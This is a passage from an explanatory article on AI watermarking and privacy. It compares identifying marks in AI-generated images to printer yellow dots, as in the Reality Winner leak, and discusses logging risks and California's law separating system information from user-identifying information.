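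The duty on platforms may affect encrypted messaging. The law covers "mass messaging" services that let users send content to more than 100 people at once and have over 2 million monthly users. WhatsApp, with its groups of up to 1,024, appears to qualify. It can't look for marks in encrypted pictures on its servers, so it would have to do so on users' phones. This would be a mild form of on-device scanning. WhatsApp would learn nothing new as long as the app showed the result only to the user.

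### What a hidden mark can reveal

Many colour laser printers add a nearly invisible pattern of yellow dots to every page. In 2005, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, decoded the dots from one series of Xerox printers and found that they recorded the printer's serial number and the date and time of printing. Manufacturers had added such codes to help governments trace counterfeit money, but most customers did not know about them.

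The dots appeared on everything people printed, including leaflets and anonymous letters. In 2017, the news site The Intercept published a leaked report from the US National Security Agency, and readers soon found dots on it that gave the printer's serial number and the time of printing. Investigators had another way to find the source, Reality Winner, because internal records showed that only six people had printed the report. Researchers in Dresden later released software that masks the dots, which lets people who know about them avoid being traced but leaves everyone else identifiable.

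An AI watermark can reveal much less than the yellow dots. If it identifies only the model that made a picture, it exposes no one, because millions of people may use that model. It becomes more like the dots if it contains a code for an account, a device or a download. A hosted provider could easily add such a code. A developer could also put a different mark in each copy of an open-weight model and record who downloaded it, but this would fail as soon as somebody shared a copy. The person named in the records might then take the blame for what a stranger made.

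Logging is riskier still. A provider records everything its system generates so that it can recognise the content later. Wilson Sonsini notes that the EU code lists this as an optional extra. The code requires providers to protect privacy when they do this, but doesn't explain in detail how. Someone who runs a model locally to avoid such a record would have good reason to object if their software began keeping one.

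California's law partly addresses these risks. It separates information about the system that made a file from information that could identify its user, and requires platforms to display only the first kind. Lawmakers could go further and prohibit marks that identify private users without their consent. These marks would mostly expose people who didn't know about them, such as a whistleblower who used a local model to tidy up a leaked memo, while organised criminals would use software that didn't add them.
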